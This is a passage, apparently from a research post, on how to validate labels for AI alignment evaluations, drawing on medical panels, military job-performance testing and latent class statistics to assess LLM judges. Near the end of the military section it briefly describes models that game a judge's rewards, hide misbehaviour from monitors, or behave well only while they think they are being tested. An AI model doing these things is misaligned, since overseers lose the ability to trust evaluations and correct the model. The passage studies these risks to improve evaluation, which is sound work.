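### Combining experts' verdicts

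Researchers who need one label per item still have to choose how to combine the experts' labels. Majority vote is the usual choice, and it works well when each expert is more likely to be right than wrong. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But when most experts would miss something, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single expert is.

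In the earlier example, every expert catches the 50 obvious transcripts and has a 20% chance of catching each of the 50 subtle ones. A majority of three experts catches a given subtle transcript 10% of the time, because at least two of them must catch it.

| How the experts decide | Subtle cases caught (of 50) | All cases caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 10 | 60 |
| Majority of three | 5 | 55 |
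| Majority of five | 3 | 53 |
| Three experts, any of whom can convince the others | 24 | 74 |

In the last row, the experts discuss the transcripts on which they differ. An expert who has found a planted bug can show it to the other two, who can check it. Discussion can therefore correct a majority's error if at least one expert noticed the problem and can demonstrate it. Adjudication, where a further expert settles the disagreements, has the same advantage if the adjudicator sees the experts' reasons and checks them. An adjudicator who only adds a vote is no better than a majority vote with one more expert. Neither method helps with the 26 subtle cases that all three experts missed, because nobody disagreed about them.

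The last row also rests on an optimistic assumption about discussion. A rater who suspects deception but can't prove it may give way to a confident senior colleague, and a persuasive rater may convince the others that there is deception when there is none.

#### Panel diagnosis

Doctors have long used discussion in this way. In a panel diagnosis, several experts consider all the relevant information about a patient and decide on a final diagnosis, which serves as the reference standard for a test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels, most often for psychiatric, heart and lung conditions.

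The panels were small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. The experts decided together in 51 studies, while 17 studies combined individual verdicts. Bertens and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend either approach, since members of a group can influence each other for better or worse. The studies were also hard to learn from because 83% left out key information about the panel, and only 36% explained what happened when members disagreed. Some authors wrote "consensus diagnosis" without making clear whether there had been a discussion.

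Several of the options that Bertens and colleagues describe would suit panels that label transcripts. Each expert can record a verdict before the meeting, so that researchers can measure the original disagreement. The panel can look at original material, such as the X-ray itself, as well as a written summary. Only nine of the 81 studies provided the original material. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be the code and the logs.

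Panels also face a dilemma over whether to see the result of the test they are checking. Withholding it prevents incorporation bias, but the experts may lack information that would have led them to the right diagnosis. Two studies used staged unblinding, in which the panel decided first without the result and again after seeing it. Researchers could do the same with an LLM judge's verdict, using the first decision to validate the judge and the second to count how many labels its reasoning changed.

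To save time, 22 of the studies sent only some patients to the full panel, usually those who were hard to diagnose. To identify the hard cases, panel members can assess patients separately and then discuss only those they disagree on. But rechecking only disagreements misses mistakes that the members share. Few studies checked for such mistakes. Ten compared the panel's diagnoses with those from another method, and only four of these used what later happened to the patients.

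#### Psychiatry's LEAD standard

Psychiatry has no blood test for most of its diagnoses, so it depends on expert judgment more than most of medicine. Robert Spitzer, who had led the writing of the American diagnostic manual DSM-III, proposed a stricter form of panel in *Psychiatric diagnosis: Are clinicians still necessary?* (1983). He called it the LEAD standard, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". Experienced clinicians diagnose the patient independently and then discuss their differences. They follow the patient over time instead of relying on one interview, and they use information from relatives, other staff and medical records.

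Extra data can correct an error that every expert would otherwise make. If a patient who drinks heavily denies it convincingly in an interview, ten psychiatrists who watch the recording may all believe the denial, but the patient's brother can tell them otherwise. Similarly, experts judging an AI agent could look at its other runs and at what it did the following week, as well as at the transcript.

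This is slow and expensive, so it is practical only for a small sample. It also can't correct a mistake in how the experts interpret the data. If a whole profession wrongly treats some behaviour as a symptom, years of observation will supply more examples of the supposed symptom.

#### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose another method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. This method needs no discussion and no new data about the case.

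Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. People who think it is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, since they know how tempting the mistake is.

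To see the rule at work with invented numbers, let 65% of people answer yes. They predict on average that 85% of people will say yes, and those who answer no predict 75%. The average prediction is

0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%

People expected 18.5% to answer "no", but 35% did, so the rule selects "no", which is right. A majority vote would have selected "yes", which got 65%. Weighting the votes by confidence might not have helped either, because people can be just as sure of the wrong city. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

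The rule can correct an error that most experts share, but only if a minority knows better and the predictions reflect how easy the error is to make. Suppose 20% of reviewers notice a subtle bug. They think it is obvious and predict that 60% of reviewers will flag the program. If the rest predict 5%, the average prediction is 16%. The actual 20% is higher, so the rule correctly selects "flag". But if the rest are used to colleagues who flag too readily and predict 20%, the average is 28%. The actual 20% is now lower, so the rule wrongly passes the program.

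The rule can also favour a minority that is wrong. Suppose 10% of reviewers flag a transcript because they believe a certain polite phrase in it is a coded signal between AI systems. They know that few people agree with them and predict that 5% will flag the transcript, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.3%, which is below the actual 10%, so the rule selects "flag". A panel of two or three experts is also far too small to estimate the percentages used in the rule.

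## How personnel psychology tested its measures of job performance

Discussion panels and the "surprisingly popular" rule are meant to get a better answer out of the same experts. Personnel psychologists spent decades trying to improve supervisors' ratings in similar ways, with little success. In the 1980s, the US military took the more expensive approach of testing thousands of soldiers on real tasks from their jobs and comparing the results with ratings, written tests and training scores.

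### Better tests, neglected criteria

Mass testing of adults began in the First World War, when the US Army tested about 1.75 million men. Employers took up testing in the 1920s, but the tests usually failed to predict who would do well at work. In *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), the National Research Council recounts that psychologists kept refining their tests but paid little attention to measuring the performance the tests were supposed to predict. John Jenkins, a Navy psychologist, remarked in 1946 that the literature from 1920 to 1940 contained hundreds of articles on constructing predictors and almost nothing on criteria.

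Austin and Villanova (1992), reviewing the 75 years from 1917 in *The Criterion Problem*, note that most of the field's pioneers had addressed the criterion problem. Gottfredson suggests it could wait because early employers were struggling with accidents and huge staff turnover, so it seemed obvious what a test should predict. By mid-century, psychologists had published hundreds of validation studies, and it was becoming clear that much more care had gone into the tests than into the criteria.

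In the Second World War, psychologists used aptitude tests to select trainee military pilots and checked the tests against completion of training. As an experiment, the Army Air Force let 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed or withdrew, compared with 24% of those in the highest. Navy psychologists under Jenkins wanted a measure of success in combat, so they asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

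The tests may still have had some value for combat. Pilots who reached the front had all passed their training, so the weakest candidates were missing from the comparison, which lowers correlations. The nominations were also opinions, and most of the men named received only one. Still, checking the tests against training alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

After the war, psychologists published thousands of articles on criteria, many of them about supervisors' ratings. Gottfredson quotes one psychologist's 1957 verdict on the field: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully." Researchers documented errors such as the halo effect, in which a rater gives an employee much the same mark for everything. They replaced labels such as "satisfactory" with descriptions of specific behaviour, trained the raters and encouraged them to keep diaries. None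 of these changes made ratings dramatically or consistently more accurate. Raters seem to form a general impression of an employee, which affects how they remember the employee's work.

### A benchmark made of real tasks

The military had a particular reason to do better. From 1976 to 1980, an error in scoring its entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), inflated low scores and let in about 250,000 recruits who would normally have failed. Congress wanted to know how these recruits were doing in their jobs. As the National Research Council explains, the Defense Department couldn't give a good answer, because it had largely assumed that the test predicted job performance.

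The U.S. Department of Defense launched the Job Performance Measurement Project in 1980, and a National Research Council committee provided scientific oversight from 1983. More than 15,000 troops in about 30 entry-level jobs took part.

Until then, the services had mainly validated the ASVAB against training school results. According to the Council's *Improving Job Performance Criteria for Selection Tests* (1991), training covers only part of a job, teaches mostly knowledge about it and requires academic skills that may matter little at work. A recruit could do well in a mechanics course by being good at exams. The project's designers wanted a criterion as close as possible to the work, so they chose to judge cheaper measures against hands-on tests, in which a soldier performs tasks from the job while an examiner watches.

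For each job, researchers cut a list of 300 to 400 tasks down to about 15. They broke each task into steps that an examiner could mark as done correctly or not. In *The Development of Job Performance Measures* (1991), the Council gives the example of a marine inspecting a grenade launcher attached to a rifle. The ten steps include pointing the rifle down range, putting it on safe and removing the magazine. A soldier's score on a task was usually the share of steps done correctly, and a critical step generally counted no more than a trivial one.

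Many tasks were too dangerous, expensive or slow to test. Only the Marine Corps included any live firing. The Army's "to shoot" tasks covered loading, clearing and maintaining weapons, but not firing them. The Marine Corps left out digging a fighting hole because it would have taken about four hours, as long as the whole test of basic infantry skills.

### Why the benchmark needed validating too

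After reviewing how the services had chosen tasks for the hands-on tests, the Council's committee expressed "some uneasiness" about whether the tests captured the essence of each job, despite their close resemblance to it. The services had relied on experts to say which tasks were important, and the experts often disagreed considerably, partly because each knew a different version of the job.

The scoring also depended on judgment. For Marine riflemen, live firing made up 25% of the total score because experts considered it important. *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), the Council's chapter on the project's correlations, reports that firing scores correlated at 0.13 with the aptitude score used to assign men to the infantry, while land navigation scores correlated at 0.51. If the experts had given more weight to navigation and less to shooting, the same aptitude test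 would have looked more valid for the same men.

Testing conditions also varied, with examiners working at many sites. The Council warns in *The Testing of Personnel* (1991) that differences between examiners or locations can create false correlations or hide real ones. For instance, if half the soldiers take two tests beside a rehearsing rock band, the noise may lower their scores on both and make the two abilities seem related. Gottfredson cites an earlier finding that military experts who gave hands-on tests typically began coaching the soldiers, as if they were still training them.

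Researchers had no higher standard to compare the tests against, but they could check whether the scores behaved as a measure of skill should. Average scores rose with time in service among recruits of every aptitude level. The part of the ASVAB about cars and workshops best predicted mechanics' hands-on scores, and the mathematics parts best predicted those of administrative specialists. This is decent evidence that the tests measured job skills, but it can't show that they measured the right ones in the right proportions.

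### How the cheaper measures compared

The Army gave soldiers in nine jobs a written test of job knowledge and a school test, which covered only what training classes had taught. It also collected ratings of how well the soldiers did their specific jobs. The table shows the correlations, with simple averages in the last row.

| Army job | Job knowledge test and hands-on | Ratings and hands-on | School test and hands-on | School test and job knowledge test |
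|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Cannon crewman | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Tank crewman | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Radio teletype operator | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Motor transport operator | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Administrative specialist | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Medical specialist | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
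| Military police | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

When the Navy and Marine Corps jobs are included, the correlations between written job knowledge tests and hands-on scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. The Army's ratings correlated with hands-on scores at only 0.18 to 0.28, so on average they shared about 6% of their variance with hands-on performance. The correlations for supervisors' ratings in the Navy and Air Force were slightly higher in some jobs, ranging from 0.15 to 0.37. Yet employers outside the military use supervisors' ratings more than any other criterion.

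#### When two written tests agree

The school tests correlated at 0.40 to 0.73 with the written job tests but at only 0.14 to 0.58 with hands-on performance. Anyone who validated a school test against the written job test would have thought it much better than its correlation with hands-on performance suggested.

The National Research Council warns of the same danger for the ASVAB, which is a multiple-choice test. If the criterion is also a written test, a good vocabulary and test-taking skill raise scores on both, so the scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the job. This is the predictor-correlated bias that Brogden and Taylor described. In all 13 jobs where researchers could make the comparison, ASVAB scores predicted the written criterion better than the hands-on one.

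The shared format may not be the only reason for the gap in the Army's table. Hands-on scores are also noisier than written test scores, but this probably explains little of the gap. In a Navy example, the Council uses reliabilities of 0.72 for a hands-on test and 0.85 for a written one. With those reliabilities, noise alone would make the school tests' correlations with hands-on scores about 8% lower than their correlations with the written job tests. They were 42% lower on average. Much of the rest could be real overlap in content, since the school tests and the written job tests both asked about facts that soldiers had learned. The data can't separate this overlap from the effect of format.

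The choice of criterion can also affect which predictor looks best. For Marine riflemen, technical aptitude best predicted hands-on performance, but verbal, quantitative and technical aptitude predicted written test scores about equally well, with verbal aptitude very slightly ahead. The apparent fairness of the selection tests also depended on the criterion. Their average correlation with hands-on performance was 0.22 for Black recruits and 0.29 for non-minority recruits. With written criteria, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.43, a much larger gap, although the two comparisons covered different sets of jobs.

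The entrance test somewhat predicted performance even on the hands-on benchmark. Its general score, the Armed Forces Qualification Test, correlated with hands-on performance at 0.10 to 0.49 across 23 jobs, with a median of 0.26. The median rose to 0.38 after researchers adjusted for the narrower range of scores among people the military had selected.

#### What ratings may capture

The low correlations for ratings could mean that raters judged badly, but they could also arise because hands-on tests left out part of what raters see. The project's designers chose to measure what soldiers can do, not what they will do from day to day. A soldier may clear a rifle perfectly for an examiner but be lazy or unreliable the rest of the week, and the soldier's sergeant would know about those lapses.

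The Army found some support for this. It grouped its measures into five aspects of performance, three of which (effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and military bearing) rested mainly on ratings and administrative records. Questionnaires about temperament and interests did little to improve predictions of technical skill, but they improved predictions of these three aspects and in some cases predicted them better than the ASVAB did. The ratings therefore weren't pure noise, but they could still have partly reflected favouritism, since a likeable soldier may have a different temperament from an unpopular one.

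The ratings and the hands-on tests may therefore be deficient in different ways. Gottfredson warns against ranking measures by their similarity to a single benchmark, because if the benchmark is flawed, the most similar measure may not be the best. Two measures can also have the same modest correlation with the benchmark for different reasons, one because it captures part of the job and the other because it shares a contaminant with the benchmark.

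### What a measure captures and whether it matters

Gottfredson divides the validation of a criterion into two questions. The first is what kind of performance the scores reflect (construct validity), and the second is whether that performance serves the organisation's goal (relevance).

A hands-on test could do well on the first question and badly on the second. It might precisely measure how well tank crews carry out routine procedures in peacetime, but the Army's goal is to win battles, in which crews must also cope with damaged equipment, missing spare parts and fear. Task lists tend to leave out rare and unpredictable work, so Gottfredson suspects that hands-on tests are less representative of jobs that require a lot of improvisation. The goal may also have several parts. SIOP points out that a hiring test may improve results in one part of an organisation and damage them in another.

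Ideally, researchers would test relevance with data on whether units with higher scores win more battles. Gottfredson thinks collecting them is seldom, if ever, feasible. Without such data, she argues, the case for relevance depends on a theory of how individual performance affects the organisation, and researchers should state that theory explicitly, including the mechanism. For example, a mechanic who repairs parts late may leave equipment idle and other people waiting. Once the theory is stated, others can examine it and may find evidence that parts of it are wrong.

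A criterion is harder to defend than a hiring test. If a test reliably predicts good work, an employer can use it without fully understanding what it measures. A criterion usually has no later outcome to predict, so researchers have to know what its scores mean before they can argue that it matters.

Gottfredson does not think consulting experts avoids this problem. Experts usually rate the importance of tasks on a list that researchers drew up, and the list reflects the researchers' own ideas about the job. Similarly, specialists who label transcripts of an AI system can judge only the situations that someone chose to simulate.

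### When scores have consequences

A criterion that works well in a study can deteriorate in use. Gottfredson calls this "susceptibility to compromise" and lists it alongside validity, reliability, cost and acceptability as a standard for comparing criteria.

Part of the deterioration comes from carelessness. Examiners may stop enforcing time limits or start giving hints. Hands-on tests are also hard to keep secret, because soldiers take them one at a time over days or weeks, and those who have finished can tell the others what to expect.

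Rewards are a bigger threat. Supervisors have little reason to distort ratings that only researchers will see, but once ratings decide pay or promotion, both supervisors and employees have a stake in them and may start to manipulate them. Gottfredson cites research in which people were scored on the same measure for a study and for official appraisal, and the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated. In those cases, showing that the study scores were valid would not show that the scores used to set pay were valid too.

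### What carries over to AI systems

The military's basic strategy applies well to alignment evaluations. Researchers could build a labor-intensive benchmark for a small sample and use it to choose among quicker measures. For a coding agent, engineers might spend a day on each of 50 sessions, running the code and reading the server logs. The researchers could then compare the engineers' findings with an LLM judge's scores and with ratings from experts who had ten minutes per transcript. As in the Army, the most convenient criterion might be the least accurate. Researchers would also need to validate the engineers' findings, since the engineers could overlook a well-hidden fault or investigate the wrong sessions.

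The warning about written tests applies almost directly to LLM judges. An LLM judge and an expert may agree partly because they read the same transcript, just as the ASVAB and a written criterion may agree partly because both are written tests. A benchmark that uses other evidence, such as what the code does when it runs, is less likely to share the errors of the judge and the expert.

The Council's sample sizes are harder to apply to alignment evaluations. It considers results from 200 to 300 people quite stable and results from 50 enough to indicate a trend. Few alignment evaluations cover that many models, and Bloom's published results cover 16, so researchers usually calculate correlations across transcripts. These correlations show whether a judge can distinguish bad transcripts from good ones, but not whether the evaluation as a whole predicts which models will behave badly in use.

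Personnel psychologists also had time to see which mistakes turned out to matter, because an employer can watch someone do much the same job for years. AI companies replace their models too often to observe them for that long.

Gaming is a more serious problem with AI systems than with workers. Workers seldom study the scale their supervisor uses, and most have only a rough idea of what earns a high mark. A developer can train a model on a judge's scores over many thousands of attempts, so the model can learn what the judge rewards without ever seeing the rubric. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this kind of training taught models to produce wrong answers that people accepted. A judge that agreed with experts before such training may not agree with them afterwards, and if the experts are misled by the same answers, their continued agreement will be weak evidence that the judge is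 right.

The military could also ignore motivation because it wanted to know what soldiers were able to do. A soldier who has never learned to clear a rifle can't fake the skill in front of an examiner. Alignment evaluations are mostly about what a model will do, and a model that would sabotage a task can easily behave well while it thinks someone is testing it. More realistic tasks help only if the model can't tell them from real work.

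## Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Few research teams can afford to have engineers spend a day on each transcript. Medical statisticians have developed cheaper methods for estimating how often imperfect labels are wrong. Some start from known error rates, while others infer them from how several raters agree and disagree.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of a model's transcripts as deceptive. The real rate is probably different, because the judge misses some real cases and wrongly flags some clean transcripts. Both kinds of error affect the flagged rate:

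flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen explained how to work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 120 of 1,000 transcripts. The true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. The judge would catch about 75 of the 93 real cases and wrongly flag about 45 clean transcripts.

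The correction works badly for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-percentage-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points. The formula also can't recover missed defects when a judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so the corrected rate was zero or below.

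*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges. Researchers estimate the judge's error rates on a calibration set that people have also labelled, and include the uncertainty in those rates in the confidence interval. If the sensitivity of 0.80 came from 100 real cases and the specificity of 0.95 from 100 clean ones, the estimate of 9.3% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, however many transcripts the judge had scored. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most transcripts are clean. The paper therefore suggests a pilot with about ten examples of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining labelling. Here, using 160 clean transcripts and 40 real cases would reduce the margin to 4.4 points.

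Prediction-powered inference is a newer alternative. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and researchers use the average difference between the people and the judge to adjust the judge's overall rate. Say the judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 300, people flag 8% and the judge flags 11%, so the judge's rate is 3 points too high and the estimate is 9%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

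estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

The estimate is 9% with λ = 1 and 8% with λ = 0, when the judge is not used. Researchers choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to resemble the transcripts under study. Rogan and Gladen's correction works even if misbehaviour is more common in one set than in the other, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, although its estimates can vary more. If the error rates are constant, researchers can calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for many models. But a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour from the judge would lower the judge's sensitivity, and the old calibration would underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

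### Error rates measured against fallible experts

Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 100 showed misbehaviour, and the expert and the judge each caught 60. If they miss the same 40 cases, the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured against the expert's labels are both 100%, and the correction leaves the flagged rate at 6% when the true rate is 10%.

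The formula still gives 6% when the judge's misses are unrelated to the expert's. The judge's measured sensitivity is then 60%, and its measured specificity is about 97%, because the 24 real cases that only the judge caught count as false alarms. Both the correction and prediction-powered inference estimate the rate the experts would report if they labelled every transcript, which is 6% for this expert. That rate is the right target when the experts' judgment defines the answer, as when customers rate an assistant's tone. When experts can be wrong, the correction leaves all their errors in the estimate.

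If researchers know the experts' error rates, they can correct for those too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a method that depends on conditional independence between the judge and the human. Suppose an expert flags 6% of cases and is known to catch 60% of real cases with no false alarms. Dividing 6% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 10%. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the expert's and both flag the same 36 cases, dividing 36 by 0.6 correctly shows that the judge caught 60 real cases.

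When the expert and the judge miss the same transcripts, they both flag the other 60, and the same step implies that the judge caught all 100. The judge's estimated false alarm rate would then have to be negative, which would at least alert the researchers. But if the judge also wrongly flagged 5% of the clean transcripts, its estimated false alarm rate would be 0.6% and its estimated sensitivity still 100%, so nothing would look impossible. The researchers would also have needed correct labels to learn that the expert catches 60%.

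### Inferring the truth from agreement

Latent class analysis estimates raters' error rates without treating any rater as correct. A latent class is a group that nobody can observe directly, such as the transcripts that really show misbehaviour. The method searches for the true rate of misbehaviour and the error rates that best explain how often the raters agree. Its basic form assumes conditional independence.

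With two raters, each transcript has four possible outcomes: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to estimate the five unknowns (the true rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity). Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using the same two tests in two populations. The second population adds three independent shares but only one unknown, its own true rate, which makes six of each.

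The solution requires that each test have the same error rates in both populations, that the true rate of disease differ between the populations, and that the tests' errors be independent given whether a person is sick. Even then, a second solution with the sick and healthy labels reversed fits the data equally well, so researchers need to know that the tests are better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, Mantoux missed 3.0% of cases and Tine 3.3%.

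The check was useful because Mantoux and Tine both measure a skin reaction, whereas Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. If the two skin tests had often missed the same patients, the culture study would probably have shown higher miss rates than the method estimated. An expert and an LLM judge who read the same transcript are also more like two skin tests than like an X-ray and a blood test.

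A judge and jury who hear the same trial are in the same position. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application of Hui and Walter's method to 411 American trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The two populations were burglary trials and car theft trials. The estimated probability that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer also questions whether error rates were constant, since the strength of the evidence varies between trials.

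With three raters, one population is enough, because there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The principle is easier to see with graded scores. If the raters' errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their accuracies, so for raters A, B and C

accuracy of A = √(r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C))

If the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, we can calculate without any correct labels that the accuracies are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

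Suppose all three raters share the error S from the earlier model, with variance 1. Each pair correlates at 0.89, so the formula gives each rater an accuracy of 0.94 instead of the true 0.67, just as the calculation with two raters did. A tenth rater with the same error would also correlate with the others at 0.89 and appear to confirm the result.

### Why a good fit proves little

Yes-or-no labels have the same problem, even when raters share no bias. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 real cases are obvious, and each rater has a 20% chance of catching each of the 50 subtle ones. If three such raters label the 1,000 transcripts, on average all three flag 50.4 of them, exactly two flag 4.8, exactly one flags 19.2, and none flags the other 925.6.

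Latent class analysis that assumes conditional independence fits these counts perfectly, but it wrongly estimates the sensitivity at 97% and the true rate at 5.5%. In effect, it treats the obvious cases as the only real ones and most of the subtle cases as clean transcripts that a rater occasionally flags by mistake. The last row of the table adds 100 real cases that no rater notices.

| Explanation | True rate | Each rater's sensitivity | Each rater's false alarm rate |
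|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.5% | 97% | 0.7% |
| 50 obvious cases and 50 subtle ones | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 that nobody notices | 20% | 30% | 0% |

All three explanations predict the same counts, so more transcripts would not show which is right.

Statisticians have developed models that allow for dependent errors. In one, each case has its own level of difficulty, which affects every test. In another, some cases always get the right diagnosis and only the rest are open to error. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong model can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the true rate. With few tests, the usual checks of model fit may not reveal the mistake. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reports that these forms of dependence are typically very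 hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

Studies with known answers show how large the errors of latent class analysis can be. Spencer discusses data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and were also assessed against a gold standard. Latent class analysis put the first test's false positive rate at 13% and its false negative rate at 16%. Measured against the gold standard, the rates were 40% and 34%. He also cites a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. According to the university's records, 26% of those who had received a D or an F denied it on the first question. The latent class estimate was 2%. Someone who hides a bad grade on one question is likely to hide it on the others, and latent class analysis classifies these consistent denials as true.

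Spencer builds on an earlier proof that, under common conditions, latent class analysis can overstate raters' accuracy but not understate it. The method finds the grouping that best fits the raters' labels, which need not match the truth.

Researchers often look for dependence by checking whether any pair of tests agrees more than the model predicts. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A standard plot identified that pair in only 12% of the datasets and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 65%. The model probably attributes the dependent pair's close agreement to accuracy, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. Researchers using two LLM judges from one family and two careful experts might therefore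 conclude that the experts, not the judges, shared errors.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, found that latent class analysis was much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard, even when it wrongly assumed independence. Whether it is better depends on the errors, though. In the example with obvious and subtle cases, latent class analysis gives a sensitivity of 97%, while comparing a judge with one expert gives 87%, which is closer to the true 60%.

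A better remedy is to establish the truth for some cases. Albert and Dodd later found that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence, according to a summary by the NIH, the American medical research agency. Koukounari and colleagues consider such results necessary when a disease is rare, and misbehaviour is usually rare in transcripts. The engineers' day-long investigations could provide these results, but only for faults that the engineers can find.

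### Methods for LLM judges

LLM judges are cheap, so researchers can easily collect the many ratings that latent class analysis needs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts Hui and Walter's approach by grouping cases according to a model's score and treating the groups as two populations. Each annotator's error rates must be the same in both groups. This assumption is doubtful for transcripts, because those with high scores are likely to include the most blatant misbehaviour, which is the easiest to catch.

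Asking one judge many times is even cheaper. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a latent class model for repeated judgments and assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest language model in its experiments barely met this condition on one benchmark, where it accepted 79% of wrong answers. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would make such a judge worse, because the vote would accept most wrong answers almost every time.

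Different judges on a panel can still share errors, as described earlier. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge.

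Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors that judges share, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. In Kohli's data, about half the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong were false verdicts that two sentences contradicted each other. When all the judges wrongly report a contradiction, latent class analysis that assumes independent errors would estimate that a contradiction is nearly certain.

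#### Bounds and alarms

A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without conditional independence, ratings can't determine the true rate exactly, but outside evidence about the judge's accuracy can narrow it to a range. If a judge flags 12% of transcripts, and researchers have established that its sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.93, the true rate is between 5% and 17%. If either minimum is wrong, for example because it came from experts who share the judge's blind spots, the true rate may be outside that range.

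*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses logic alone to detect inaccurate judges. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on a transcript, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 transcripts, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. A researcher who requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one judge falls short, but not which one.

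The general method goes through every possible number of correct answers of each type and checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement. It raises an alarm if there is no case in which they could. The method assumes that each question has a correct answer but assumes nothing about how errors are related, and it should give no false alarms.

Corrada-Emmanuel's own illustration contains a mistake, though the mistake doesn't affect the principle. In the example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers judge 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, and Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on each of the three possible verdicts. The recorded verdicts would allow both to exceed 50% on all three if, for example, the first answer was better in 7 cases, the second was better in 13, and 5 were ties.

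The alarm depends on disagreement, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that it can't warn anyone when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. It would not go off for the thousand transcripts where the judge and the expert miss the same 40 cases.

#### Ranking models without knowing their scores

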